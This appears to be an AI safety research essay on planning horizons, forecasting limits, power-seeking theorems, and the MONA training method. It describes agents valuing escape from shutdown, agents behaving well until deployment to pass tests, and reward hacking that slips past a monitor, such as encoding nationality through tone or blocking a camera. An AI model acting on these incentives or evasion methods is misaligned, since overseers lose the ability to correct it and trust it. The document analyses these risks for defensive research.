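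The evidence also comes entirely from people, whose abilities cover a narrow range, so the limits it finds may not apply to better models. A study of farmers and sailors in 1900 would probably have found that the cleverest could forecast the weather five days ahead no better than the rest. Satellites and computers have since made useful five-day forecasts routine.

Barak accepts that abilities far beyond the human range might make a difference, but sees no evidence that they would. The essay bases this doubt on a comparison with simple computers, which become universal past a certain threshold, meaning that they can run any program given enough time and memory. Barak and Edelman think humans passed a similar threshold, after which a society's resources matter more than any one member's intelligence. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that two universal computers can differ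 enormously in efficiency. Similarly, two learning methods can eventually reach the same answer even though one needs far more data.

### Does growth escape the limit?

Kosoy's main objection is to the argument from chaos. After enough collisions, knowing where a billiard ball started doesn't help predict where it is on the table. Kosoy argues that this result holds only in a bounded system, like the table, and that resources and technology have no relevant bound. Economic growth and technical progress have continued for a long time without settling into a fixed pattern. Physical limits must stop them eventually, but humanity is so far from those limits that an AI could have plenty of room to plan better than people do.

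A savings fund shows why growth matters. After 50 years, a fund that earns 7% a year will be about 2.6 times as large as one that starts with the same amount and earns 5%. The manager of the larger fund doesn't have to predict the return in any particular year, and the fund never loses its early advantage.

Barak and Edelman divide the future into a predictable trend and chaotic noise. They think a fairly simple rule captures the trend about as well as anything could, so great skill adds little. They also argue that complex rules are more sensitive to noise. Suppose a forecast depends on 21 yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the forecaster gets each one wrong 10% of the time. A rule based on whether most of the answers are yes will still give the right result about 80% of the time, but a rule based on whether the number of yeses is odd will do so only 50.5% of the time,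 because a single mistake reverses the result.

This is a good reason to distrust strategies in which every step has to go right, but a rule can be hard to find even if it is simple to use. The essay points out that undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover. A better model might find simple long-run rules that people have missed, and an AI adviser could then explain them. That would support the essay's claim that humans with AI advisers can keep up, but the humans would be planning further ahead because of the better model.

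Kosoy was not persuaded by the division into trend and noise and asked for a more rigorous version. In Kosoy's view, linked processes run at many speeds, and the faster ones influence the slower ones as they settle. A planner could therefore choose a goal for a slow process, such as the growth of an industry, and work backwards to the quicker steps needed to reach it. Neither side has shown how much of the long-run future such a planner could control.

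### Forecasts over 25 years

Records of real forecasts offer a more direct test, but usable ones are scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are too vague to score and that others depend on information that is no longer available or reliable.

A rare exception is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists and well-educated generalists estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that various borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

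The errors in the table are Brier scores. The simple rule always forecasts the actual frequency of changes, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | New nuclear powers | Border changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Simple rule's error at 25 years | 0.105 | 0.174 |
| Specialists' error at 25 years | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Specialists' skill at 25 years | About 50% | About 14% |
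| Specialists' average error, all periods | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' average error, all periods | 0.057 | 0.092 |

Specialists still forecast with considerable skill 25 years ahead on questions about nuclear weapons, and they did much better than generalists. Their knowledge gave them no advantage on questions about borders, where errors grew 2.5 times as fast. How far ahead people can forecast therefore depends heavily on the question.

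Some of the results favour Barak and Edelman. An elaborate method of combining the forecasts worked best at 5 and 10 years, but a plain average was slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues also suggest that asking a few questions might reproduce much of the specialists' skill on nuclear weapons: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes that its survival is at risk, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions or aid could change its mind. If so, the predictable part was simple. But the generalists, who were neither stupid nor uninformed, did not predict it as well as the specialists, so recognising the right questions took more than modest skill.

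The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent only about a minute on each country. It also could check forecasts against only one course of events. The nuclear specialists thought a nuclear war less likely than the generalists did, so one early war would have made them look worse on that question. The results on nuclear weapons may not apply to other subjects, because in Tetlock's earlier work on forecasts of one to five years, specialists had trouble predicting changes in leadership, policy and the economy better than simple rules did. Like most forecasting questions, the ones in this study also didn't cover the effects of different actions.

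### Rivals who respond to predictions

A strategist's actions also provoke responses. Barak and Edelman argue that long-term strategy is so uncertain partly because it involves many people, each hard to predict. As with the parcel's train connections, one mistake is enough to spoil the whole sequence. An agent that predicts 80% of a rival's replies, with independent errors, will foresee ten in a row only 11% of the time. At 90% the figure is 35%, so better models do help with this part of the problem.

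Better models help less against a rival who is trying to be unpredictable. Suppose two shops each choose one of two biscuits to discount every week. The first shop gains when the choices differ, and the second gains when they match. If the first shop's agent learns to predict the second shop's choices, the second shop can toss a coin instead, after which no model can predict its choice more than half the time. This limit applies even one week ahead and doesn't depend on chaos.

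A forecast can also change what it predicts. A shop that expects a sugar shortage may buy early, and if every shop has the same forecast, they may cause the shortage sooner. As everyone's models improve, each agent has to predict rivals who are acting on better predictions. The period over which an agent can predict reliably could then stay the same or shrink, even as its model becomes more accurate on any fixed test.

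But strategic responses sometimes make the future easier to predict. If a shop cuts its prices and its rivals always match the cut, a manager can predict the result without knowing anything else about them. One of the successful forecasters of 1997 reasoned that Israel and the United States were watching the Middle East and would make it hard for countries there to build a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that pressures that push a system back towards balance may make it more predictable over the long range.

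### What this implies for epistemic myopia

An agent can often judge the broad effect of an action without predicting the details. Tetlock and colleagues point out that structural engineers can't say when a house will slide down a hill, but can estimate how the risk rises with the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations. Similarly, an agent running a biscuit company may be unable to forecast sales for any week next year, but it can still tell that a permanent discount from its supplier will save money every week. The unpredictable part of sales is much the same with or without the discount, so it has little effect on the choice. A limit on how far ahead an agent can forecast details therefore need not limit how far ahead it is justified in planning, unless it can't tell whether the broad effect will be good or bad. A price cut, for example, might either win customers or start a ruinous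 price war.

If Barak and Edelman are right, better models will extend detailed plans only up to some finite horizon, and epistemic myopia beyond it will be permanent. A firm could then keep its AI short-sighted without losing much to competitors. But their reply to Kosoy complicates this, because if simple rules can predict long-run trends, even an agent with a crude model may have good reason to act on those trends now. Diminishing returns to skill would still limit how much a better model helps, but poor prediction would not justify a short horizon for those trends.

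Even a small advantage in strategy could matter if an agent used it often enough. An agent that wins 51% of equal and independent contests has about a 53% chance of winning most of 11 contests, but about a 98% chance of winning most of 10,000. A single company makes few ten-year bets, so it might hardly notice the advantage. An AI system that advised thousands of companies could benefit much more, as long as their bets did not all fail for the same reason.

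If Kosoy is right, better models will keep finding long-run advantages that people and short-sighted tools miss, and epistemic myopia will be temporary wherever growth leaves room for such advantages. Builders would then face pressure to lengthen their agents' horizons, because firms that refused would fall behind. Tetlock's results suggest that this pressure would vary by question. A better model might justify much longer plans on questions like nuclear proliferation, where expertise still helped after 25 years. But even specialists did little better than a simple rule at predicting where borders would move, and it is unclear whether a better model would do much better than they did.

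## When a longer horizon gives an agent reasons to shape the distant future

Firms that lengthen their agents' horizons to keep up with rivals would want better long-run decisions. According to the last premise of the argument from prediction error, they would also get agents with control incentives over the distant future. The supplier's discount was one example. The same calculation applies whenever an agent gives something up now to gain something later, such as money, computing power or the trust of its overseers.

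### How an agent crosses a threshold

Suppose an agent can acquire a resource that costs 1 unit of reward now and returns 0.2 at every later step. With a discount factor of γ, the returns are worth

0.2(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.2γ/(1 − γ) = 0.2(h − 1)

where h is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The purchase pays only if 0.2(h − 1) is more than 1, so an agent with an effective horizon below 6 declines and one with a horizon above 6 accepts.

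A gradual improvement in the model can therefore change the agent's behaviour abruptly. If the owner set the horizon by the best-horizon formula, with L = 13.6, the agent would start buying the resource at about 3,900 samples per state–action pair. Going from 3,800 samples to 4,000 would lengthen the horizon only from 5.9 steps to 6.1, but the agent would go from leaving the resource alone to buying it. These numbers are only illustrative, because the formula comes from a worst-case bound and real agents need not follow it.

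The incentive grows gradually. With 4,000 samples, the agent gains only about 0.01 by buying, so a tiny penalty would stop it, but with a horizon of 100 steps it gains 18.8. An overseer who tested a penalty soon after the behaviour appeared might find that it worked, then find years later that it no longer did.

If a resource costs c and returns r per step, the threshold is a horizon of 1 + c/r. An agent with many opportunities would start with those that recover their cost fastest, so its overall behaviour might change more gradually than its choice about any one resource. If the agent becomes skilled enough to acquire the resource for 0.5 instead of 1, the threshold falls from 6 steps to 3.5, and an agent with a fixed horizon of 4 will start buying it. An agent's incentives can therefore change as it becomes more capable, even if its horizon stays short.

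A longer horizon can also remove an incentive, as in Grand-Clément and Petrik's example of a choice that changed and then changed back as γ rose. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar case, in which an agent chooses between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed gain that is followed by an equal loss. The agent prefers the delayed gain only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. If grabbing a resource provokes a harmful response later, the agent most likely to grab it is one that foresees the gain but gives the response little weight.

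Greater foresight can also make an agent more careful. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) considers agents that have to keep a budget from running out. In its example, the agent takes a risky action when it plans 100 steps ahead but not when it plans 200 steps ahead. A shop owner would welcome this caution in an agent that handles the shop's money. But the agent is cautious because a longer horizon makes staying in operation more valuable to it, which also gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

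### What it is worth to an agent to avoid shutdown

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) puts a price on that reason. An agent earns a reward of r at each step, and people shut it down with probability p at each step. It can accept this, or it can confront them at a one-off cost of C, after which the risk of shutdown is gone. The two choices are worth

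accept: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

confront: r / (1 − γ) − C

If an agent gets a reward of r = 1 per step and has a 1% chance of being shut down at each step, ending that risk is worth about 0.8 to it with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, about 50 with γ = 0.99 and about 909 with γ = 0.999. The agent gains by confronting people if that value is greater than C, the reward it loses by doing so.

In these formulas, a risk of shutdown shortens the horizon just as discounting does. With γ = 0.999 and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, the agent's horizon is 91 steps instead of 1,000. But the agent may be able to reduce the risk of shutdown, whereas making itself more patient would gain it nothing by its current standards. An owner who relied on frequent shutdowns to keep an agent short-sighted would therefore give it a motive to prevent them.

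This very simple model assumes that confrontation always ends the risk and that the agent's ability stays the same. An agent that expected to become more capable might do better to wait.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

These examples concern agents with particular rewards. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked whether similar incentives arise for most goals that an agent might have. They define an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

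power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The reward function R assigns a reward to each state, and V* is the most reward the agent could get under R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave, such as shutdown, has a power of 1/2. A state where it can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

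Turner and colleagues determine what "most" goals favour by taking a reward function and counting every way of swapping its rewards among the states. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and will end up forever in one of four states, one of which is shutdown. If the four rewards all differ, there are 24 ways to assign them, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six. With 1,000 final states, shutdown gets the highest reward in one in every 1,000 assignments.

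Their theorem generalises this count. Agents that maximise long-run average reward tend not to end up in any particular final state, and so tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other states within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's own score.

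The horizon matters because this result is for γ = 1, where only the long run counts. At γ = 0, an agent looks only at the next state, so if the states' rewards are independent random numbers, it is as likely to enter a room with few options as one with many. Turner and colleagues prove that an action that gains power at γ = 1 also gains power when γ is close enough to 1, but they don't say how close. Their results that hold at every γ require one set of options to contain an exact copy of the other, which they say is hard to satisfy.

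The theorems don't directly cover hoarding resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Gaining power can also mean taking a longer route to a goal. In one of their examples, a longer route leads to three possible final states, and a more direct route leads to two of the same three. The longer route gives the agent more power, but the direct route is better for two-thirds of reward functions.

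The results also assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it behaves optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimal behaviour and requires only that changing a setting can redirect the agent's choice. For example, if an agent chooses A when its setting is 1 and B when it is any number from 2 to 6, five of the six settings lead to B. The theorem does not cover an agent that always chooses A. It explains the tendency to seek power by the number of outcomes each option makes available, and it does not require a particular planning horizon.

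### Objections to counting goals

Most criticism of the theorems starts from the fact that training doesn't pick goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares an agent to someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more swaps that favour crime, without making crime any more likely. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, and that some goals are more likely than others.

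Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how one describes the world. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The theorems' reasoning would then imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland, so designers could solve the problem by offering agents this option. If a sensible agent would instead treat all of Dreamland as equivalent to shutdown, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

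This is a serious objection to counting states, but the resource example doesn't rely on counting them. The agent's reward in that example is given, and the resource helps it earn more. Thorstad's remaining objection applies to the example, though. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, yet Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, out of concern for other things. Similarly, an agent that foresees the supplier's discount might still refuse to over-order if it also cares about dealing honestly. A longer horizon gives an agent a reason to acquire resources, but how strongly it acts on that reason depends on its other goals.

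Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, without assuming that goals take the form of discounted rewards. However, Tarsney also proves that no suitable measure of power can rank all of an agent's options. For example, choosing money over information may give an agent more power in one respect and less in another, so an observer who doesn't know its goals can't predict the choice. The choice is easier to predict when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal.

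Turner has since agreed with a critic that studying optimal policies was misguided, because trained agents are far from optimal and may not pursue the reward they were trained on. Turner later came to see the theorems as informative about agents that plan with goals of their own. If so, they support the fourth premise for agents that already have long-run goals, but do not show whether training will produce such agents.

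### The case against building long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) reaches a much stronger conclusion without counting goals. Cohen and colleagues start with an agent trained to maximise a reward that people can withhold. If the agent plans over a long horizon far better than humans do, it has a strong incentive to remove people's control over the reward when it gets the chance. They argue that "long-term planning agents" in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control.

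The article defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, which prefers one plan over another when it expects the first to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. In a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy Podcast, Cohen explained that even an agent that had secured the highest possible reward could always further reduce the chance that someone would interrupt it. That chance never reaches zero, so the agent would always have a use for more energy and resources.

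This reasoning assumes that the agent can understand the world at least as well as people can, that it doesn't rule out gaining reward by interfering with the process that delivers it, and that taking control is possible. Cohen applies it to a particular class of agents and doesn't predict that developers will build them. Cohen thinks some long-term planners would be harmless or even "magnificent", but nobody yet knows how to make those reliably.

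Cohen and colleagues think that testing, the usual method, is unlikely to show which kind an agent is, because a tester can't safely give a dangerous agent a real opportunity to escape control. The tester could simulate the opportunity instead, but an agent that recognises the simulation has a reason to behave well until people deploy it. Cohen expects that such tests could work for years on every agent too weak to recognise the simulation, then fail on the first one that can. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planners and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

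The testing problem depends on the agent's objective horizon, since an agent that cares only about its score in the present test has no reason to hide what it would do later. The argument is hard to check because it concerns agents more capable than any yet tested, and it predicts good behaviour in weaker agents. An opponent could reasonably reply that tests of weaker agents still show what kinds of goals training tends to produce.

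### Foreseeing the future without caring about it

These arguments all concern agents whose objectives extend far into the future, and better prediction alone doesn't create such an objective. The table shows the net value of the resource from the earlier example to four agents. Two can foresee only three steps and have no value function to estimate the rest, while the other two predict everything perfectly.

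| | Foresees 3 steps | Foresees everything |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.8 (effective horizon 5) | −0.61 | −0.20 |
| γ = 0.99 (effective horizon 100) | −0.41 | +18.80 |

Three of the agents decline the resource. Better predictions change the behaviour of the agent with γ = 0.99 but not that of the agent with γ = 0.8.

Cohen proposed a design along these lines, called Boxed Myopic AI. The agent works in a sealed room, perhaps talking with one person, and cares only about the reward it receives before the session ends. When the person presses the button to leave, the session ends before the door opens. A sufficiently intelligent agent would understand how its advice might affect the whole world, but none of those effects could change its reward. Cohen concedes that such an agent would be inconvenient for many uses because it couldn't interact with the economy at high speed.

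An agent that is indifferent to the distant future may still cause lasting harm by accident, or do damage for a gain that arrives before the session ends. But because of its indifference, better prediction does not give it long-run incentives.

Designers can also break the link between a long objective and a wish to keep running. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. In their small grid worlds, an agent can press a button that makes the game last longer. They score its neutrality as

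−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

where Pr(l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, an agent that always chooses the longer game scores 0, and one that chooses each half the time scores 1. A neutral agent can still try to do well within whichever game it gets, but it doesn't try to extend the game. Cullen and colleagues consider the method promising, though grid worlds are a long way from the agents that worry Cohen.

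### How long-run goals could arise anyway

Agents would most likely get long-run goals from their builders. Joe Carlsmith, in a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, points out that people want help with goals such as making their company as profitable as possible in a year. They will probably train agents to pursue such goals, but this gives them no reason to create agents that care about the state of the galaxies in the year five trillion. Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, adds that myopia and the other known remedies seem to unavoidably make agents less capable, which would put cautious developers at a disadvantage.

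Safety training can also make a model care about the distant future. Carlsmith gives the example of a user who asks for help building a bomb. The developer wants the model to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years, so a short training session is meant to instil concern about distant harm.

Carlsmith doubts that long-run results always require agents with long-run goals. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally within a year and don't know how, but can recognise a good next step when you see one. An agent that cares only about your immediate approval could get you there by proposing one good step after another, without having any goal that extends a year ahead. This approach fails if you can't tell good steps from bad ones, and Carlsmith accepts that someone could fairly easily turn such an agent into a dangerous long-term planner.

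An overseer's judgment can also unintentionally give an agent reason to consider the future, even when its training sessions are short. If the shop's owner scores each week's orders by how much they are likely to help the shop over the coming year, the agent will do best by predicting the year's results and aiming for the ones the owner will like. This is probably common, because people rarely judge work without thinking about its consequences. MONA deliberately uses an overseer's foresight in this way. The agent then plans only toward results that the overseer can foresee and approves of, unless the agent comes to care about the results themselves instead of the score.

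Selection among agents can favour long-term behaviour without anyone judging its future effects. Suppose a developer trains 100 biscuit agents on each day's profit, and every 50 days replaces the worst 50 with copies of the best 50. The training rewards only that day's profit, but the replacement favours agents that did well over the whole period. In the resource example, an agent that spends 1 on the resource on the first day has earned 9.8 from it by the fiftieth. In experiments, David Krueger and colleagues found that adding such an outer loop sometimes produces non-myopic behaviour. The selected agents need not be planners, since they might only repeat habits that were profitable before. Developers who discard their less successful models apply a weaker version of the same pressure, because they compare far fewer candidates.

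A language model might pick up long-run goals by imitation. If a user asks it to run a business as a famous entrepreneur would, it may adopt the entrepreneur's ambitions as well as their style. This is plausible for models trained on the writing of people with long-term plans, but the model may drop the goals when it stops playing the role.

Another, more speculative proposal is that training favours simple goals, and "maximise profit" is simpler than "maximise profit until midnight on Sunday". The two goals earn the same score as long as they never conflict. But when the agent could give up profit this week for more next week, training on weekly profit would penalise the simpler goal.

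The other proposal, from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, begins with an agent that has acquired the wrong goal, such as selling only one brand of biscuit. If it cares only about this week, it pursues that goal openly and scores badly. Caring about later weeks gives it a reason to order stock sensibly for now, so that training doesn't change its goal. This raises its score, so training could favour the longer horizon. This would require the agent to understand how training might change it, and extending its horizon would have to be easier than correcting its goal. This shouldn't be treated as the default outcome, but it would be the hardest route to detect, for the reasons Cohen gives about testing.

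An agent with a short-term objective can serve long-run goals through trade. A customer could offer the biscuit agent extra profit this week in return for a binding promise to reserve stock next month. The agent's own goal is still short-term, but the customer's longer-term goal now affects what it does. In a stranger kind of trade, today's agent makes sacrifices for tomorrow's because it assumes yesterday's agent did the same for it. Ordinary training would select against this, since each sacrifice lowers today's reward.

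Only deliberate design requires a builder to want a longer horizon. Better world models would make several of these routes easier, because an agent has to predict well to anticipate an overseer's view of the coming year or to work out what training will do to it. Better prediction can therefore make long-run goals more likely, but it isn't enough to produce them.

### What current agents show

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for very long tasks took unwanted actions during limited internal use, and links them to the model's persistence. But a persistent agent can still have a short-term objective. It might make a thousand attempts to finish a job by Friday and care about nothing that happens on Saturday. The report is therefore good evidence that agents that work for longer have more chances to do harm, but weak evidence that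 they have acquired aims for the distant future.

Researchers have begun to vary agents' horizons directly. *CEO-Bench* (2026), a simulation in which agents try to maximise a company's cash, cut the period from 500 days to 50 in one experiment. No model finished the shorter version with more cash than it started with. This result measures competence, and we can learn little about what a competent agent would acquire from one that can't make money over 50 days. Wang and colleagues separated lookahead from step-by-step reasoning more cleanly in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, but they measured whether agents answered questions correctly.

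*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) comes closer to the resource example. In its simulated job market, agents choose between bidding for work now and training for better work later. Agents that reason only one period ahead bid too often and train too little. This suggests that longer planning leads agents to acquire more of what they can use in the future. Persistence is an unlikely explanation, because the agents are choosing what to do, not how long to keep trying. But the resource here is a skill, which an agent can acquire without taking anything from anyone.

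*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) instead looks for self-preservation in logical inconsistencies between a model's decisions. Researchers could combine such a measure with a controlled change of horizon by giving agents the same task, tools and number of attempts, and changing only whether the score counts what happens after the task ends. If the agents scored on later events gathered more resources or did more to avoid shutdown, persistence could not explain the difference. Repeating the test with better and worse world models would show whether better prediction strengthens the effect, and whether it leaves the other agents' behavior unchanged, as the table of four agents implies.

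## Reasons for short-sighted agents that do not rest on prediction error

If an agent could predict everything, prediction error would give its owner no reason to keep its horizon short. Search would still take computation, but that is a reason to limit how far the agent looks ahead, not to shorten its objective. Some problems, such as ordering fresh bread, would still need little foresight. The main remaining reasons for a short objective concern safety. The agent's goal may be wrong, or the agent may pursue it through long strategies that nobody else can understand. Better predictions make the agent more capable in both cases, which gives the owner more cause for concern.

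### A horizon fixed by design

Holtman's short-time-horizon agent, which plans only N steps ahead, works with two versions of the world. In the "learning world", it acts indefinitely, records what happens and learns to predict the results of its actions. At every step it uses those predictions to build a "planning world", finds the best policy there and takes the action that policy specifies. Holtman deliberately makes the planning world inaccurate by ending it after N steps, whereas an ordinary agent's planning world is as accurate as its learning allows.

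More data improves the predictions inside the planning world but doesn't change the horizon N. Even what Holtman calls a perfect learner, whose predictions eventually match the real world, would ignore rewards after step N. The definition also has no value function, so the agent can't add an estimate of those later rewards at the end of its plan.

In the supplier example, the agent has to over-order for 20 days, at a cost of £5 a day, to win a discount worth £10 a day. If it values later days as much as earlier ones, an N-day plan costs £100 and gains £10 for each day after the twentieth, so the agent starts the scheme only if N is above 30. With N = 7 it never starts, however well it understands the supplier. But it may finish a scheme that it began for another reason. If Christmas demand leads it to place large orders for 16 days, four more days of over-ordering cost £20, and the discount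 then saves £30 in the remaining three days of the seven-day plan.

Holtman recommends several independent safety mechanisms for any powerful agent. Another design in the same paper stops the agent if the total reward it expects in its planning world exceeds a set limit, as a defence against a sudden jump in its power. A better world model could push the expected reward past that limit, but it can't lengthen the planning horizon N.

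### Near-term reward plus approval

A designer can set N directly only in an agent that plans explicitly. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to training. The goal is to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns the reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

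Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because early steps can weaken the checks on later ones, and because reinforcement learning can find strategies that no human understands. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that top players first thought was a blunder. AlphaGo won the game, and because the rules of Go define winning perfectly, the win showed that the strategy worked. When the reward is flawed, a strategy that overseers don't understand may score well because it is brilliant or because it exploits the flaw, and they may be unable to tell which.

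MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises the reward now plus all expected later rewards. MONA favours the action a, in situation s, that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. This has the same form as a planner that adds a value function to its simulated rewards. But a value function learns from what happened after earlier actions, while approval must not depend on what the action led to. The overseer can ask the agent for an explanation, use a model of human preferences or commission months of research, as long as nobody checks the result before scoring the action.

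The biscuit agent's score each evening would be the day's profit plus the owner's estimate of how much that evening's order would benefit the shop later. It would order stock, because the owner knows that biscuits sell. It would also court the supplier if the owner understood and liked that scheme. It would earn no approval for pursuing a scheme that made no sense to the owner.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

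The central theorem uses the same notion of a control incentive as the argument from prediction error. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the immediate reward, the approval, and the situation that immediately results, but not over any later situation or reward. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over all later situations and rewards as well.

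The proof uses a diagram in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it directly affects. Under a criterion from Everitt and colleagues, an agent has a control incentive over X if and only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through X, to something it is maximising. In ordinary training, a path runs from today's action through tomorrow's situation to tomorrow's reward. MONA leaves no such path, because the agent no longer chooses today's action to maximise tomorrow's reward, and no arrow runs from tomorrow back to today's approval.

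The accuracy of the agent's world model appears nowhere in this proof. Farquhar and colleagues also distinguish reward hacking from the overfitting that Jiang and colleagues studied, since a wrong reward can cause hacking even when the agent generalises perfectly. The case for MONA is based on the limits of the overseer's understanding, so a better world model doesn't weaken it. A better model may strengthen the case by giving the agent more strategies that the overseer can't follow.

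Under the theorem's conditions, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, which may differ from the trained model's goals.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced what the model learned to do in the first step.

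In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agent earned less reward but did better on high-quality tests it had never seen. The researchers had to tell the model it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems to improve, and they think this subtly affected its learning.

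In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In this artificial dataset, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, although a monitor checking for references to nationality found almost none.

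The agent conveyed nationality through its tone. One summary described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English applicant with identical details, it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

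The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, at which point a camera sees it and ends the episode. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. As the researchers lengthened the agent's horizon, this hack became more common. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports figures from the released data for a version with a neural network:

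| | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These results show that the method can work as the theorem predicts, but on very small problems. The language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three settings to make multi-step hacking easy to produce.

### When approval depends on results

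Multi-step hacking returned in the loan task when the researchers based approval on an outcome, the reward a frozen copy of the model received after finishing the task. The agent soon learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of the summary. Its optimisation was as short-sighted as before, but its approval now depended on how the copy finished the task.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that more powerful forecasts can cause similar trouble. Suppose the overseer sets approval by a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward but not explain why, and the overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. If the overseer instead runs the agent to the end of the task in a perfect simulator and scores the result, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

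Better world models could thus undermine MONA by changing how the overseer scores actions. A shop owner with an excellent simulator would be tempted to score each order by its simulated effect on the year's profit, which would in effect train a long-horizon agent again. Approval is safest when it depends on whether the overseer could use the action in a plan of their own. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often too restrictive, and expect that the right approach will usually be for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be, given that the agent will continue acting.

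Heath tested approval from a learned overseer instead of an exact one. One classifier estimated the chance of intended behaviour, another estimated the chance of hacking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings were run only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

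### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does nothing to prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, for example, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough that an overseer can judge it and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. Nobody knows how small that is for a system far more capable than people.

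Short-sightedness also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid longer hacks. An agent may take the first step of one because that step looks good in itself, and then need little foresight to finish, as with the Christmas orders. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such hacks, because they consider an agent very unlikely to stumble on a harmful long strategy that still looks good.

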